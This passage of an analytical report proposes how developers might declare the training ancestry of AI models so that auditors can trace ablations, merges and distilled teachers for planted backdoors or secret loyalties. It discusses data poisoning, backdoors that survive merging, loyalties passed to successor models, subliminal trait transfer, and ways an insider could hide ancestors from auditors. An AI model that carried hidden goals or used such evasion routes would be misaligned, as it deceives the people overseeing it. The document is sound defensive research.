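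The laboratory also ran 200 ablations. In one of them, A17, researchers trained a small classifier to recognise good web pages, and it worked so well that they used it to filter the data for P. From the other 199, they learned only which settings and methods worked. The answers used to train S2 came from an unreleased teacher model, made in two runs, T1 and T2. That makes 208 runs in all: six that produced the released weights, two for the teacher and 200 ablations. The averaging involves no training and doesn't count as a run, but it gets its own entry in the declaration.

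Tracing starts with H, which began from the averaged weights. Those lead back to S1, S2 and S3, then to C, and then to P, which began from random weights. S2's training answers lead to T2 and from there to T1, which used a public dataset. P's data leads through the filter to A17, which began from random weights and learned from human-written labels. The declaration therefore lists nine runs. If the same filter had also chosen T1's data, there would still be nine, because each ancestor is listed once, however many paths lead to it. If S3 had used a reward model, the run that trained the reward model would be the tenth.

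| Rule | Runs declared | What it misses in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run only | 1 | Everything before the hotfix | Almost none |
| Weight ancestry | 6 | The filter from A17, and the teacher | Low, since developers usually keep these checkpoints |
| Weight and data ancestry | 9 | Nothing, if the arrows are correct | Moderate, since every team must record which models made or chose its data |
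| Whole laboratory | 208 | Nothing, if the list is complete | Very high, mostly for runs that passed on no weights or data |

The last-run rule is close to useless. A company could even make its declaration less informative by issuing a hotfix, because the hotfix run would replace a much more important run as the only entry.

Weight ancestry is a serious option because it takes little effort to trace and auditors can check parts of it against the weights. But the three runs it leaves out are convenient for an insider to tamper with. The teacher has no customers who might notice odd behaviour, and A17 was one of 200 experiments when it was trained. Adding data ancestry is worthwhile because it closes both gaps and only lengthens the list from six runs to nine.

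Declaring all 208 runs would include those nine, but if auditors could examine only nine runs closely and chose them at random, they would have about a 4% chance of examining A17. With the shorter list, they would certainly examine it.

The longer list's one advantage is that it doesn't depend on the arrows. If an insider deleted the arrow between A17 and P, a trace would produce eight runs and look complete. A17 would still appear among the 208, although nothing would mark it as important. Tracing by weights and data is the best of the four rules, but it needs an independent check for missing arrows, such as a tamper-evident log of the laboratory's runs.

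The numbers are invented, and a real trace would be longer, because a frontier model may have dozens of reward models and synthetic-data jobs behind it. The trace would still grow only with the number of things that went into the model, so a thousand more experiments that contributed nothing to the model would not lengthen it.

### Why small runs have to stay on the list

A developer with a long trace will want to leave out the smallest runs. In the example, this would remove A17 before almost anything else, even though its classifier was used to choose which web pages P learnt from. Suppose P trains a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If A17's classifier has 400 million parameters and learnt from a billion tokens, training it took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly one 37-millionth of P's compute.

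Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve this. An ordinary ablation that trains a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, fifty times as much as A17. Any cut-off low enough to include A17 would therefore also include the other ablations, and the laboratory would again have to declare everything.

Poisoned data can be equally small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and planting a loyalty might take more documents. Still, a cut-off set as a percentage of training would rise as models grew, while the number of poisoned documents needed hardly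 rose in these experiments. An attacker who knows the cut-off can also split one job into several that each fall below it.

A better way to save effort is to record less detail about small ancestors. Each could have a short entry giving its fingerprint, its inputs, how it was used and who approved that use. Auditors could then ask for more on the few that worried them.

### When each model helped make the next

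The trace in the example was short because no earlier AI model had helped make the teacher or the filter. In practice, one often will have. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes frontier models as increasingly automating the development of their successors. If each of a company's models filtered data and graded answers for the next, the trace runs back through every generation.

Tracing a model's ancestors eventually reaches an end, though it may be very far back, as long as each checkpoint has its own node in the graph. All the arrows then point forward in time, so the graph has no loops. A single node for "the production model" would create a loop when conversations with the deployed model are used to train its next version.

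*Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans* recounts a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described how somebody could hide a flaw in a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Because programmers use one compiler to build the next, the flaw could pass into all later versions. Davidson's note for Forethought describes an AI equivalent, in which a secretly loyal model tampers with development so that its successors share the loyalty. Davidson expects this to become possible only when AI does nearly all of a company's AI research.

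Some software can be traced back to a starting point that people can check, but AI developers can't easily do the same for a model. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the Guix project could build its software entirely from source. Its graph of more than 22,000 nodes starts from one 357-byte program, which is short enough for a person to check by hand. Random weights are an equally clean starting point for a model's weights, but its training data and grades can still come from other models. A laboratory that wanted a clean root would have to give up its model-written data, AI graders and learnt filters, and find web text without AI writing in it. The resulting model would probably be much weaker. Auditors also couldn't rebuild a suspect model and look for differences, as they can with much software, because training runs differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

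So the trace has to stop somewhere less certain, most practically at an earlier model that an auditor has attested. Each declaration then covers only the work since the last one. But a weak attestation weakens everything after it. SLSA's summaries count how many of a product's dependencies reached each level of assurance, and an attestation could include a similar count. A customer could then see whether the sixth model in a chain depended on a fifth that auditors had tested only from outside.

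Mistakes also build up over the generations. If each attestation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a line of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong attestation. One may be enough to compromise later traces, since they stop at the attested model and don't cover its ancestors. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because auditors who use the same methods will keep missing the same things. An attestation used as a stopping point should therefore expire after a few years, and the developer should keep the old weights and data so that auditors can re-examine them with better methods.

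A developer's first declaration has no attested ancestor to stop at, so the developer has to trace the model's ancestors as far back as the records go and mark the oldest ones as unattested. This may be tolerable for now, since Banerjee and Aarne thought that models in 2026 could not yet scheme for an attacker. But even without scheming, an old model could pass on something that a person had planted in it.

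Code is a different case, because Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts that people can understand by reading, such as scripts and prompts, from trained artifacts that they can't, such as weights. If the fifth model wrote training scripts for the sixth, auditors can read the scripts, and the trace can stop once the declaration names the fifth model as their author. If it wrote or chose training data, the trace must continue, because data can carry a hidden trait that a careful reader would miss.

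This stopping rule for code is the easiest part of the scheme to attack. It assumes that somebody reads the scripts, but in a lab where AI writes most of the code, the reviewer may be another copy of the model that wrote them. Auditors could require a second review by a model from a different developer, or by a person when the code handles training data or rewards.

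## Ablations and other experimental runs

The trace in the worked example leaves out 199 of the laboratory's 200 ablations because researchers used only the lessons from them. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it is safe only if lessons from an experiment can't introduce a hidden goal into the model.

### What the experiments are for

A full training run costs too much for trial and error, so developers try ideas on a small scale first. In an ablation, they might train two small models, one with a set of textbooks in its data and one without, and compare their test scores. Scaling tests help developers judge whether a result will hold at full size. Developers train models of several sizes by the same recipe, plot each model's error against the compute it used, and extend the curve to the compute planned for the full run. Many runs fail. Some crash or become unstable, and others finish but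 show that an idea doesn't work, which can keep developers from spending $100 million on it.

Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a similar approach to research inside Anthropic. Researchers there ask whether answering a research question would help improve Claude. Useful results go to the people planning the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

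### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs seem to account for roughly a tenth to a quarter of developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI made the first careful estimate, for OpenAI's spending in 2024. It put R&D compute at about $5 billion, based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year. It estimated that the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, excluding the "derisking runs" that prepared for them.

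Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

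MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model's family.

The rest of the money paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Some of the work on the data and models would count as ancestry. No developer appears to have published how much went to each. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If OpenAI's other R&D work got half as much computation out of each dollar as the final runs did, the final runs would have made up about 18% of the operations.

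Other figures support this. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because projections put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than half of it, or at least $4.45 billion, on R&D. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, or at most about 13% of that R&D spending. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic released several models and also uses other chips.

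A declaration that covered all R&D would therefore include several times as much spending as one that covered only the final runs. The paperwork would grow by a much larger factor, because experiments are small. The billion-parameter ablation described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would cost about $450 on chips rented at $2 an hour each and running at 15% of their peak speed. A billion dollars would pay for about two million such ablations.

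Experiments also contain many of a developer's trade secrets. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learned what works could copy a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff did see that evidence, so confidential access is possible, but a company will agree to it more readily for nine runs than for two million.

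### Three routes into a released model

An experiment can affect a released model in three ways. The developer may reuse the experiment's weights, for example by continuing to train a model from a scaling test that went unusually well. It may reuse data or a tool from the experiment, as with ablation A17 and its web-page classifier. Or it may keep only a conclusion drawn from the results.

If a developer reuses an experiment's weights, data or tools, the experiment becomes an ancestor and the developer has to declare it. This reuse is called promotion. It can happen months after the experiment, and a different team may do it.

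An experimental run belongs in the declared training process if later training uses its weights or data, whether or not it succeeded. If a run becomes unstable and engineers restart from its last good checkpoint, the failed run is an ancestor of everything trained from that checkpoint. A successful ablation falls outside the process if nobody uses its weights or data again.

### Why the lessons can usually stay out

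The best argument for leaving out experiments that only informed researchers' choices is that the developer declares the resulting settings anyway. Suppose one researcher chose a learning rate after fifty ablations, and another chose the same rate by rolling a die. If they use the same data, code and starting weights, their runs will produce the same range of possible models. An auditor who knows the learning rate can judge its effect without knowing how the researcher chose it.

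In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built this exemption into a system for checking training runs. A researcher explores freely, and nobody records this work. When a candidate is ready, the researcher posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, design, settings and procedure of one run, and a second researcher checks that the run followed it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring the procedure earlier would force researchers to commit before knowing what works, or to write something too vague to check.

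SciCheck caught most of the tampered runs and rejected at most 4.4% of the honest ones, but it was tested only on models with no more than 500,000 parameters. The tampering consisted of mislabelled data, altered training steps and invented runs. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a case where a researcher honestly follows a harmful blueprint, and they say that SciCheck doesn't verify how a researcher arrived at a blueprint. Their results are good evidence that the exemption is practical, but they leave its safety largely untested.

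A developer can probably leave an ablation out of the declaration safely when the result leads it to add something to the training process. If somebody fakes an ablation to make a poisoned dataset look useful, the dataset still appears in the declaration and auditors will trace it. Removals are harder to deal with, because a faked result might persuade a developer to drop the training examples that teach a model to be open about whom it serves, and a list of what went into the model would not show the loss. The developer should therefore also declare what it removed from the previous model's recipe, with a short reason for each removal. Auditors could then ask to see the few experiments behind the removals that worry them.

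### How much a choice can pass on

When researchers use an experiment to pick one of N options, that choice can pass on at most log₂ N bits from the experiment, so a choice among 64 settings passes on at most 6 bits. This holds even if an attacker controls every experiment and the researchers follow the results blindly, because the attacker can only determine which of the 64 settings they use. Twenty such choices pass on at most 120 bits, the space that fifteen letters take up in a plain text file.

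Now suppose the team trains 64 models and releases one. The choice still conveys only 6 bits, but the team is also releasing all the weights that the chosen run produced. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each holds 16 trillion bits, and tampering in its training run could have affected any of them. Only the chosen run is therefore an ancestor, but the declaration should state how many candidates there were and how the team chose between them.

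Choosing training data falls in between. Picking 10,000 examples out of a million can convey about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, because there are so many possible choices. This helps explain how selection alone could give models new preferences in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. A list of which documents to keep is therefore data, even if the researcher who wrote it thinks of it as a lesson, and the experiment that produced it belongs in the declaration.

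The limit restricts the amount of information, not the harm it can do. One bit is enough to choose a poisoned dataset over a clean one, so the limit is reassuring only if auditors can examine whatever the developer chose. Somebody could also choose settings to favour a trait. If 64 runs varied at random in how favourably their models described some company, the most favourable would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that run's settings might give a model a noticeable slant. Chance variation is much less likely to produce a model that hides its slant and acts on it.

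### When an AI system runs the experiment

The European Commission's exclusion for exploratory research covers lessons learnt by humans, but AI systems now do much of the learning. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Air Street Press. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents proposed and ran their own experiments over 800 hours. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also looked at 129 points where its researchers had taken a detour, and Claude suggested a better next step in 64% of them. Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher overall, but it does suggest that researchers will increasingly take its advice.

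In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a weakness if the concern is that those models can't be trusted. AI-driven work used a smaller share of Anthropic's R&D compute, about 12% in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

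According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But someone who approves a summary written by an AI agent may never have looked at the underlying results. Human control of research may also not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The date is very uncertain because the extrapolation extends a short, steep trend, but an exemption that depends on a human learning the lesson could soon cover much less than it does now.

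The 6-bit limit applies whether a person or an AI makes the choice, but AI systems can make far more choices. Ten thousand choices among 64 options can convey 60,000 bits, enough for about 1,200 words of text. A large research staff might make as many, but its members have different aims and would not all push the model the same way. Copies of one AI model might all push it the same way, because they share the same weights and therefore any hidden goal in them.

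The number of experiments is also likely to grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that compute limits how many ideas researchers can test, so a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute.

AI systems also record their lessons as code. A lesson may be a single number, but a 500-line change to the training software holds 160,000 bits at 40 characters a line. The person who approves the change may understand the number and skim the rest.

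Developers have a strong objection to treating any model that helped with the research as an ancestor, which is that this would include everything. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, several past versions of Claude would be ancestors of each new one, along with their data, teachers and filters. Researchers also use these models to fix bugs, summarise papers and talk through ideas, and nobody could record every conversation that influenced a decision. Every declaration would list nearly the same things, so auditors would learn little about what was different in how a particular model was made.

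The objection rules out full tracing, but the developer can still record which AI led an experiment that changed a production setting. The declaration can give only the fingerprint of that AI's weights, as it does for code that an AI wrote. If auditors later find a hidden goal in that AI, they can look up which settings it influenced.

For the settings that matter most, the developer should also have someone repeat a sample of the AI-led experiments using code that the AI didn't write. Repeating a small ablation costs a few hundred dollars and would expose a false result, but not a bias in which experiments the AI proposed. To look for that bias, researchers would have to propose some experiments of their own without asking the AI first.

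## Merged and averaged weights

Weights from an experiment can end up in a released model without further training, because engineers can average them with the weights of other models. Averaging is the simplest kind of merging, which means computing a new set of weights from two or more existing sets. The worked example contained one merge, the average of fine-tuning runs S1, S2 and S3. Some real models contain several merges, with the result of one used as an input to another.

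### How merging works

ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, writes a merge as a weighted sum:

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₙMₙ

M₁ to Mₙ are the parents, each a complete set of model weights, and w₁ to wₙ are their respective shares. The shares usually add up to 1, and in a plain average each share is 1/n. The parents need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others.

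Suppose a weight is 0.50 in a base model. One team fine-tunes a copy and the weight rises to 0.62. Another team fine-tunes a separate copy and it falls to 0.46. The average is 0.54, and merging software repeats this calculation for every weight in the model. Adding half of each team's change to the base gives the same result (0.50 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.54). Averaging models fine-tuned from the same base therefore keeps the base weights in full and scales down each model's changes.

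The parents may be checkpoints from a single run. Weights fluctuate from step to step during training, and averaging smooths out these fluctuations. Developers usually get a similar effect by lowering the learning rate (roughly, the size of each step) near the end of a run, and *WSM* (2025) shows which checkpoint averages can approximately replace that reduction.

Other merges combine branches that engineers trained separately from a shared starting point. The branches may differ only in the random order of their data, or each may specialise in a subject such as coding.

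Engineers can also subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's, multiply the difference by some factor, and add the result to a model. In the example, adding both teams' differences with a factor of one gives 0.58. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that with two specialists and a factor of one half, this is the same as averaging the specialists.

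The remaining variant merges an adapter into the base model. An adapter is a small add-on that stores a fine-tune's changes while the base stays frozen. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might consist of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. Multiplying the matrices gives a change for every weight in the layer, which engineers add to the base. The company then no longer needs the adapter file, so nothing in the model's files shows that there was one.

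### Who merges models

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model both mentioned merging, but ByteDance Seed noted that neither company had disclosed its method in detail. In ByteDance's experiments, averaging checkpoints raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test from 54.3 to 61.6.

Later reports disclose more. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) says that Nvidia's final base model was a weighted average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, weighting later ones more heavily. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) explains that Ling 2.0's developers averaged the 32 late checkpoints that did best in validation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the average of two runs with different random seeds beat one of them by 2.9 points in mathematics and the other by 1.6, so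 the developers continued from the average.

Cohere relied on merging even more heavily, according to *Command A* (2025). Separate teams trained expert models from a common starting model, and Cohere merged the experts twice, once after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The coding team also merged models while building its expert. It trained several versions with different random seeds, merged the best two or three, and repeated this in a second stage. Finally, it merged the model produced by reinforcement learning with the checkpoint that reinforcement learning had started from.

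Some developers now combine their specialist models by distillation instead. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with twelve specialists. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) at the video company Kuaishou use both methods. They average a model with six specialists trained from it, then distill the specialists into the averaged model. Averaging alone recovered 24% of the specialists' gains, the best merging method they tried recovered 42%, and their full recipe recovered 97%.

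The leading American companies have not made public how much they merge weights. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

### What a merge adds to a declaration

Auditors can check a merge far more easily than a training run. If they have the parent models, their shares and the code, they can repeat the merge and get exactly the same file, unlike with a training run. Merging six models of a trillion parameters takes about 10¹³ operations, which one H100 chip can do in less than a second, so reading the 12 terabytes of files takes most of the time. The declaration also has to record any later compression, as well as the number format and the order of addition, because rounding can change the last digits.

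Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting a model's production into repeatable steps, which auditors can check by fingerprint, and training steps, which need evidence about the process. Merging is a repeatable step.

This works only if the developer keeps the parent checkpoints. Nvidia saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, so a 500-billion-token window contains about 20. At two bytes per weight, those checkpoints take up 4.8 terabytes for a 120-billion-parameter model. For a trillion-parameter model with 32 parents, the total is 64 terabytes, about one three-thousandth of the 200 petabytes needed to save every step of a long run.

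If the developer leaves a parent out of the declaration, the recomputed file won't match the released one. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in OLMo 2 1B, an open model. The released file's fingerprint differed from that of the checkpoint named in the documentation as its source. This model came from a single checkpoint, and the mismatch may have an innocent cause. Outsiders could find it only because the developer had published both files.

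A match shows that the arithmetic is right, but not where the parents came from. Someone could present a merged parent as the product of an ordinary run. Each parent therefore needs its own record of its data, graders and teachers, and these records account for most of the work.

| Kind of merge | What the declaration lists |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | The run once, with each checkpoint's fingerprint and share |
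| Separately trained branches | The shared base once, and each branch's run and data |
| Added difference | The model that received it, the fine-tuned model, the base subtracted from it, and the factor |
| Folded adapter | The base, and the run and data that produced the adapter |

Averaging checkpoints of one run adds almost nothing to a declaration, since they all have the same history, but merging experts can add a great deal. A declaration can cover several merges in a row with one entry because, as *Command A* notes, a weighted average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average. For example, if engineers average A with B, then average the result with C, the final model is ¼A + ¼B + ½C. But if someone trains the model between merges, as Cohere did, the intermediate model needs its own entry.

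### Whether planted behaviour survives

The effect of averaging on a planted behaviour depends first on whether someone planted it before or after the branches split. Tampering in the pretraining run P would reach S1, S2 and S3, and averaging them would not dilute it, for the same reason that the base weight of 0.50 stayed whole in the example. If the tampering was only in S2, the average would contain a third of the change that S2 made to the weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the general rule that a change held by one of N parents shrinks to 1/N of its size.

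A merge that keeps a third of a weight change does not necessarily keep a third of the resulting behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested this with adapters that other researchers had trained to give bad medical or financial advice. As a side effect, that training made the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a harmless adapter made up 10% of the merge, the medical models kept about 78% of this broader misbehaviour. At 25% they kept between 30% and 51%, depending on the model, and at 50% they kept about 1%. But when a medical adapter was merged with a financial one, the broader misbehaviour stayed at 83% to 96% in every mix, because both adapters produced it.

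The bad advice the adapters were trained directly to give usually faded more slowly than the broader misbehaviour that came as a side effect. In one case, with a harmless share of 40%, the model kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of the broader misbehaviour. A company that checked only for the broader misbehaviour could therefore approve a merged model that still gave harmful medical advice. A secret loyalty is also trained in directly, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to how it would fade.

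These were adapters on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody had designed them to survive merging, though an attacker might design one that does. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes earlier research in which an attacker contributes one compromised parent model and the merged model inherits its backdoor. Researchers have proposed defences, but it is difficult to remove the backdoor without damaging the model's ordinary abilities.

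A parent's small share of the average doesn't justify leaving it out of the declaration, even though its ordinary behaviour may well fade. An attacker would know about the exemption and could plan for it. Later training can also restore what averaging removed. In Kuaishou's recipe, each specialist has only a one-seventh share of the average, but it then serves as a teacher. Most of its abilities come back, and a hidden trait might come back with them.

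### Searches that try thousands of merges

Because merging takes so little compute, developers try many combinations and keep the best. Cohere's engineers adjusted the shares partly by judgement and partly by brute force, and found that testing a candidate took much more compute than making it. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes three averaging windows that engineers could compare at each saved checkpoint, which allows about 3,000 merges over a training run of 25 trillion tokens. Larger searches need shortcuts, since even 20 checkpoints have more than a million possible subsets. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a greedy method whose compute grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

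Software can run the whole search for merge proportions. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an automated trainer merged two of its models with shares of 25% and 75%, and the result passed 12 of 50 validation tasks. A merge with shares of 30% and 70% passed only 5, so the trainer kept the first version. With so few tasks, part of that gap may be luck.

The declaration can leave out the rejected merges. The parent models, their shares and the merging code completely determine the selected merge, and choosing it from 3,000 candidates passes on less than 12 bits of information.

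As with a choice among training runs, the developer should still declare how many merges it tried and which test it used to choose among them, since a biased test could favour a merge in which a planted trait had survived. This declaration can be short. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes its merge search in an appendix, with the formulas, the checkpoints and the reason the developers kept an unmerged checkpoint instead.

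A search that adjusts very many shares needs stricter treatment. Six shares of 16 bits each hold 96 bits, and six shares for each of 100 layers would hold 9,600 bits, which is still a small amount. But a search that set a separate share for every weight would have nearly as much freedom as training, so the developer should declare it as a run.

Some merges are only experiments. *MergeMix* (2026) merges models trained on different kinds of data to find out which proportions work best. If the developer takes only those proportions from the merges and uses them in a new run, it can leave the merged models out of the declared process, like other ablations.

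### Parents from outside the company

Developers also build on weights they did not train. Kuaishou's model began as Qwen3.6, from Alibaba, another Chinese company. ByteDance Seed cites an earlier merge of two public models, WizardLM and WizardMath, that raised the score on a school mathematics test from 2.2 to 66.3.

The tracing procedure stops at an outside file once the developer has recorded its fingerprint. This is a bigger concession for weights than for a dataset, because auditors can read a dataset. The declaration should therefore state the outside parent's share, and whether anyone has attested it or at least tested it separately. If the developer doesn't list the parent, tests that infer parentage from weights may help. *Witness Overlap* (2026) correctly placed merged checkpoints as descendants of a known root about 96% of the time.

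An auditor could also rebuild a merged model without its outside parent and compare how the two versions behave, an option that training rarely allows. Cohere's engineers used similar "leave-one-out" merges, each omitting one expert, to find experts that were harming the others. The comparison would reveal only the behaviour that the auditor thought to test, and if the developer had trained the model after merging, the auditor would have to repeat that training. The method also can't be used when the outside model is the shared base, as at Kuaishou, because every branch depends on it.

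### Listing a parent and counting its compute

Erben and colleagues warn that legal compute thresholds could discourage companies from merging models, even though merging is a useful technique. When a developer merges two independently trained models, the compute used to train both could count toward the threshold, although the merged model is nowhere near twice as capable.

This is a sound objection to careless counting. Suppose the base took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of three branches took another 10²⁴. Adding the three branches' full totals counts the base three times and gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶, far above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which gives 9.3 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

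The objection is much weaker against a declaration, which lists parents without adding up their compute. The European Commission counts the training of merged models towards its threshold, but auditors would need to know which parents were merged even if a regulator dropped that rule. Listing a fourth branch creates no new legal duty and requires one more set of records, most of which a careful team already keeps.

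It would still discourage some merges, mainly those with a parent whose history nobody can document. A developer can still use such a parent and declare the gap, and auditors can then decide whether to sign.

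## Distillation from unreleased internal models

Distillation lets a developer give a student model much of its teacher's ability without copying any weights, often so that the student costs less to run. The teacher may be an internal model that nobody outside the company has tested.

### How a teacher trains a student

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every word (strictly, every token) that could come next. A student can learn from these probabilities directly. The standard loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

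L = Σ T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three words are possible, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.085. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

The developer can also have the teacher generate answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. Each position then provides one word instead of the full set of probabilities. Over many answers, each word appears about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so training on the text changes the student in the same direction, but with more noise.

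In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it word by word. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a version that swaps the teacher and student in the formula, which gives more weight to words the student tends to use. The paper describes the method as increasingly common in post-training.

On-policy distillation is awkward to audit because the student generates the training text. The teacher influences training only through its probabilities, which take a lot of space to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a billion positions fill 100 terabytes. A trillion-parameter teacher takes only two terabytes, and an auditor who has both the teacher and the student's text can recompute the probabilities.

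### Undisclosed teachers in practice

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said it had distilled the model from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. Outsiders had no way to test Behemoth, although they could download Maverick. Because Behemoth's weights were still changing, an auditor would have needed to know which checkpoints Meta used for distillation, not just the model's name.

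Disclosure of teacher models in 2026 is uneven. The reports on Solar Open 2 and on Kuaishou's model describe the specialist models that served as teachers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* names QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which both have public weights, as the models that wrote the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3. The same post traces some of Gemini 3 Flash's unwanted habits to a teacher used in its supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but doesn't identify it.

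### The subliminal learning experiments

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues published experiments suggesting that the teacher's identity matters even if auditors can read what it wrote. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then used the remaining answers to fine-tune a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 that never saw the instruction about owls.

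According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. When the teacher had no favourite, the figure was 12%. The effect, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

The researchers then used a teacher that tended to give malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

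The results depended heavily on the models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but that Cloud's team found it for only four animals (cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes) in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The preference for owls didn't transfer when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and a Qwen model was the student. Cloud's team concluded that teacher and student largely had to come from the same base model.

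Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance. Tang and colleagues recount another test that counts against Hickok's suspicion. When Cloud's team shuffled the numbers across answers, transfer in the smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. If a few symbolic numbers had carried the trait, shuffling them should have made little difference.

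### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation that depends on the shared base. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base by a small change t. On any given input, this moves the teacher's output by about Jt, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

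s = ηJᵀJt

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is s·t = η|Jt|², which can't be negative because it contains a square. So the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and t no longer describes the gap between the two models. The argument covers only small changes, and it doesn't predict which traits will transfer.

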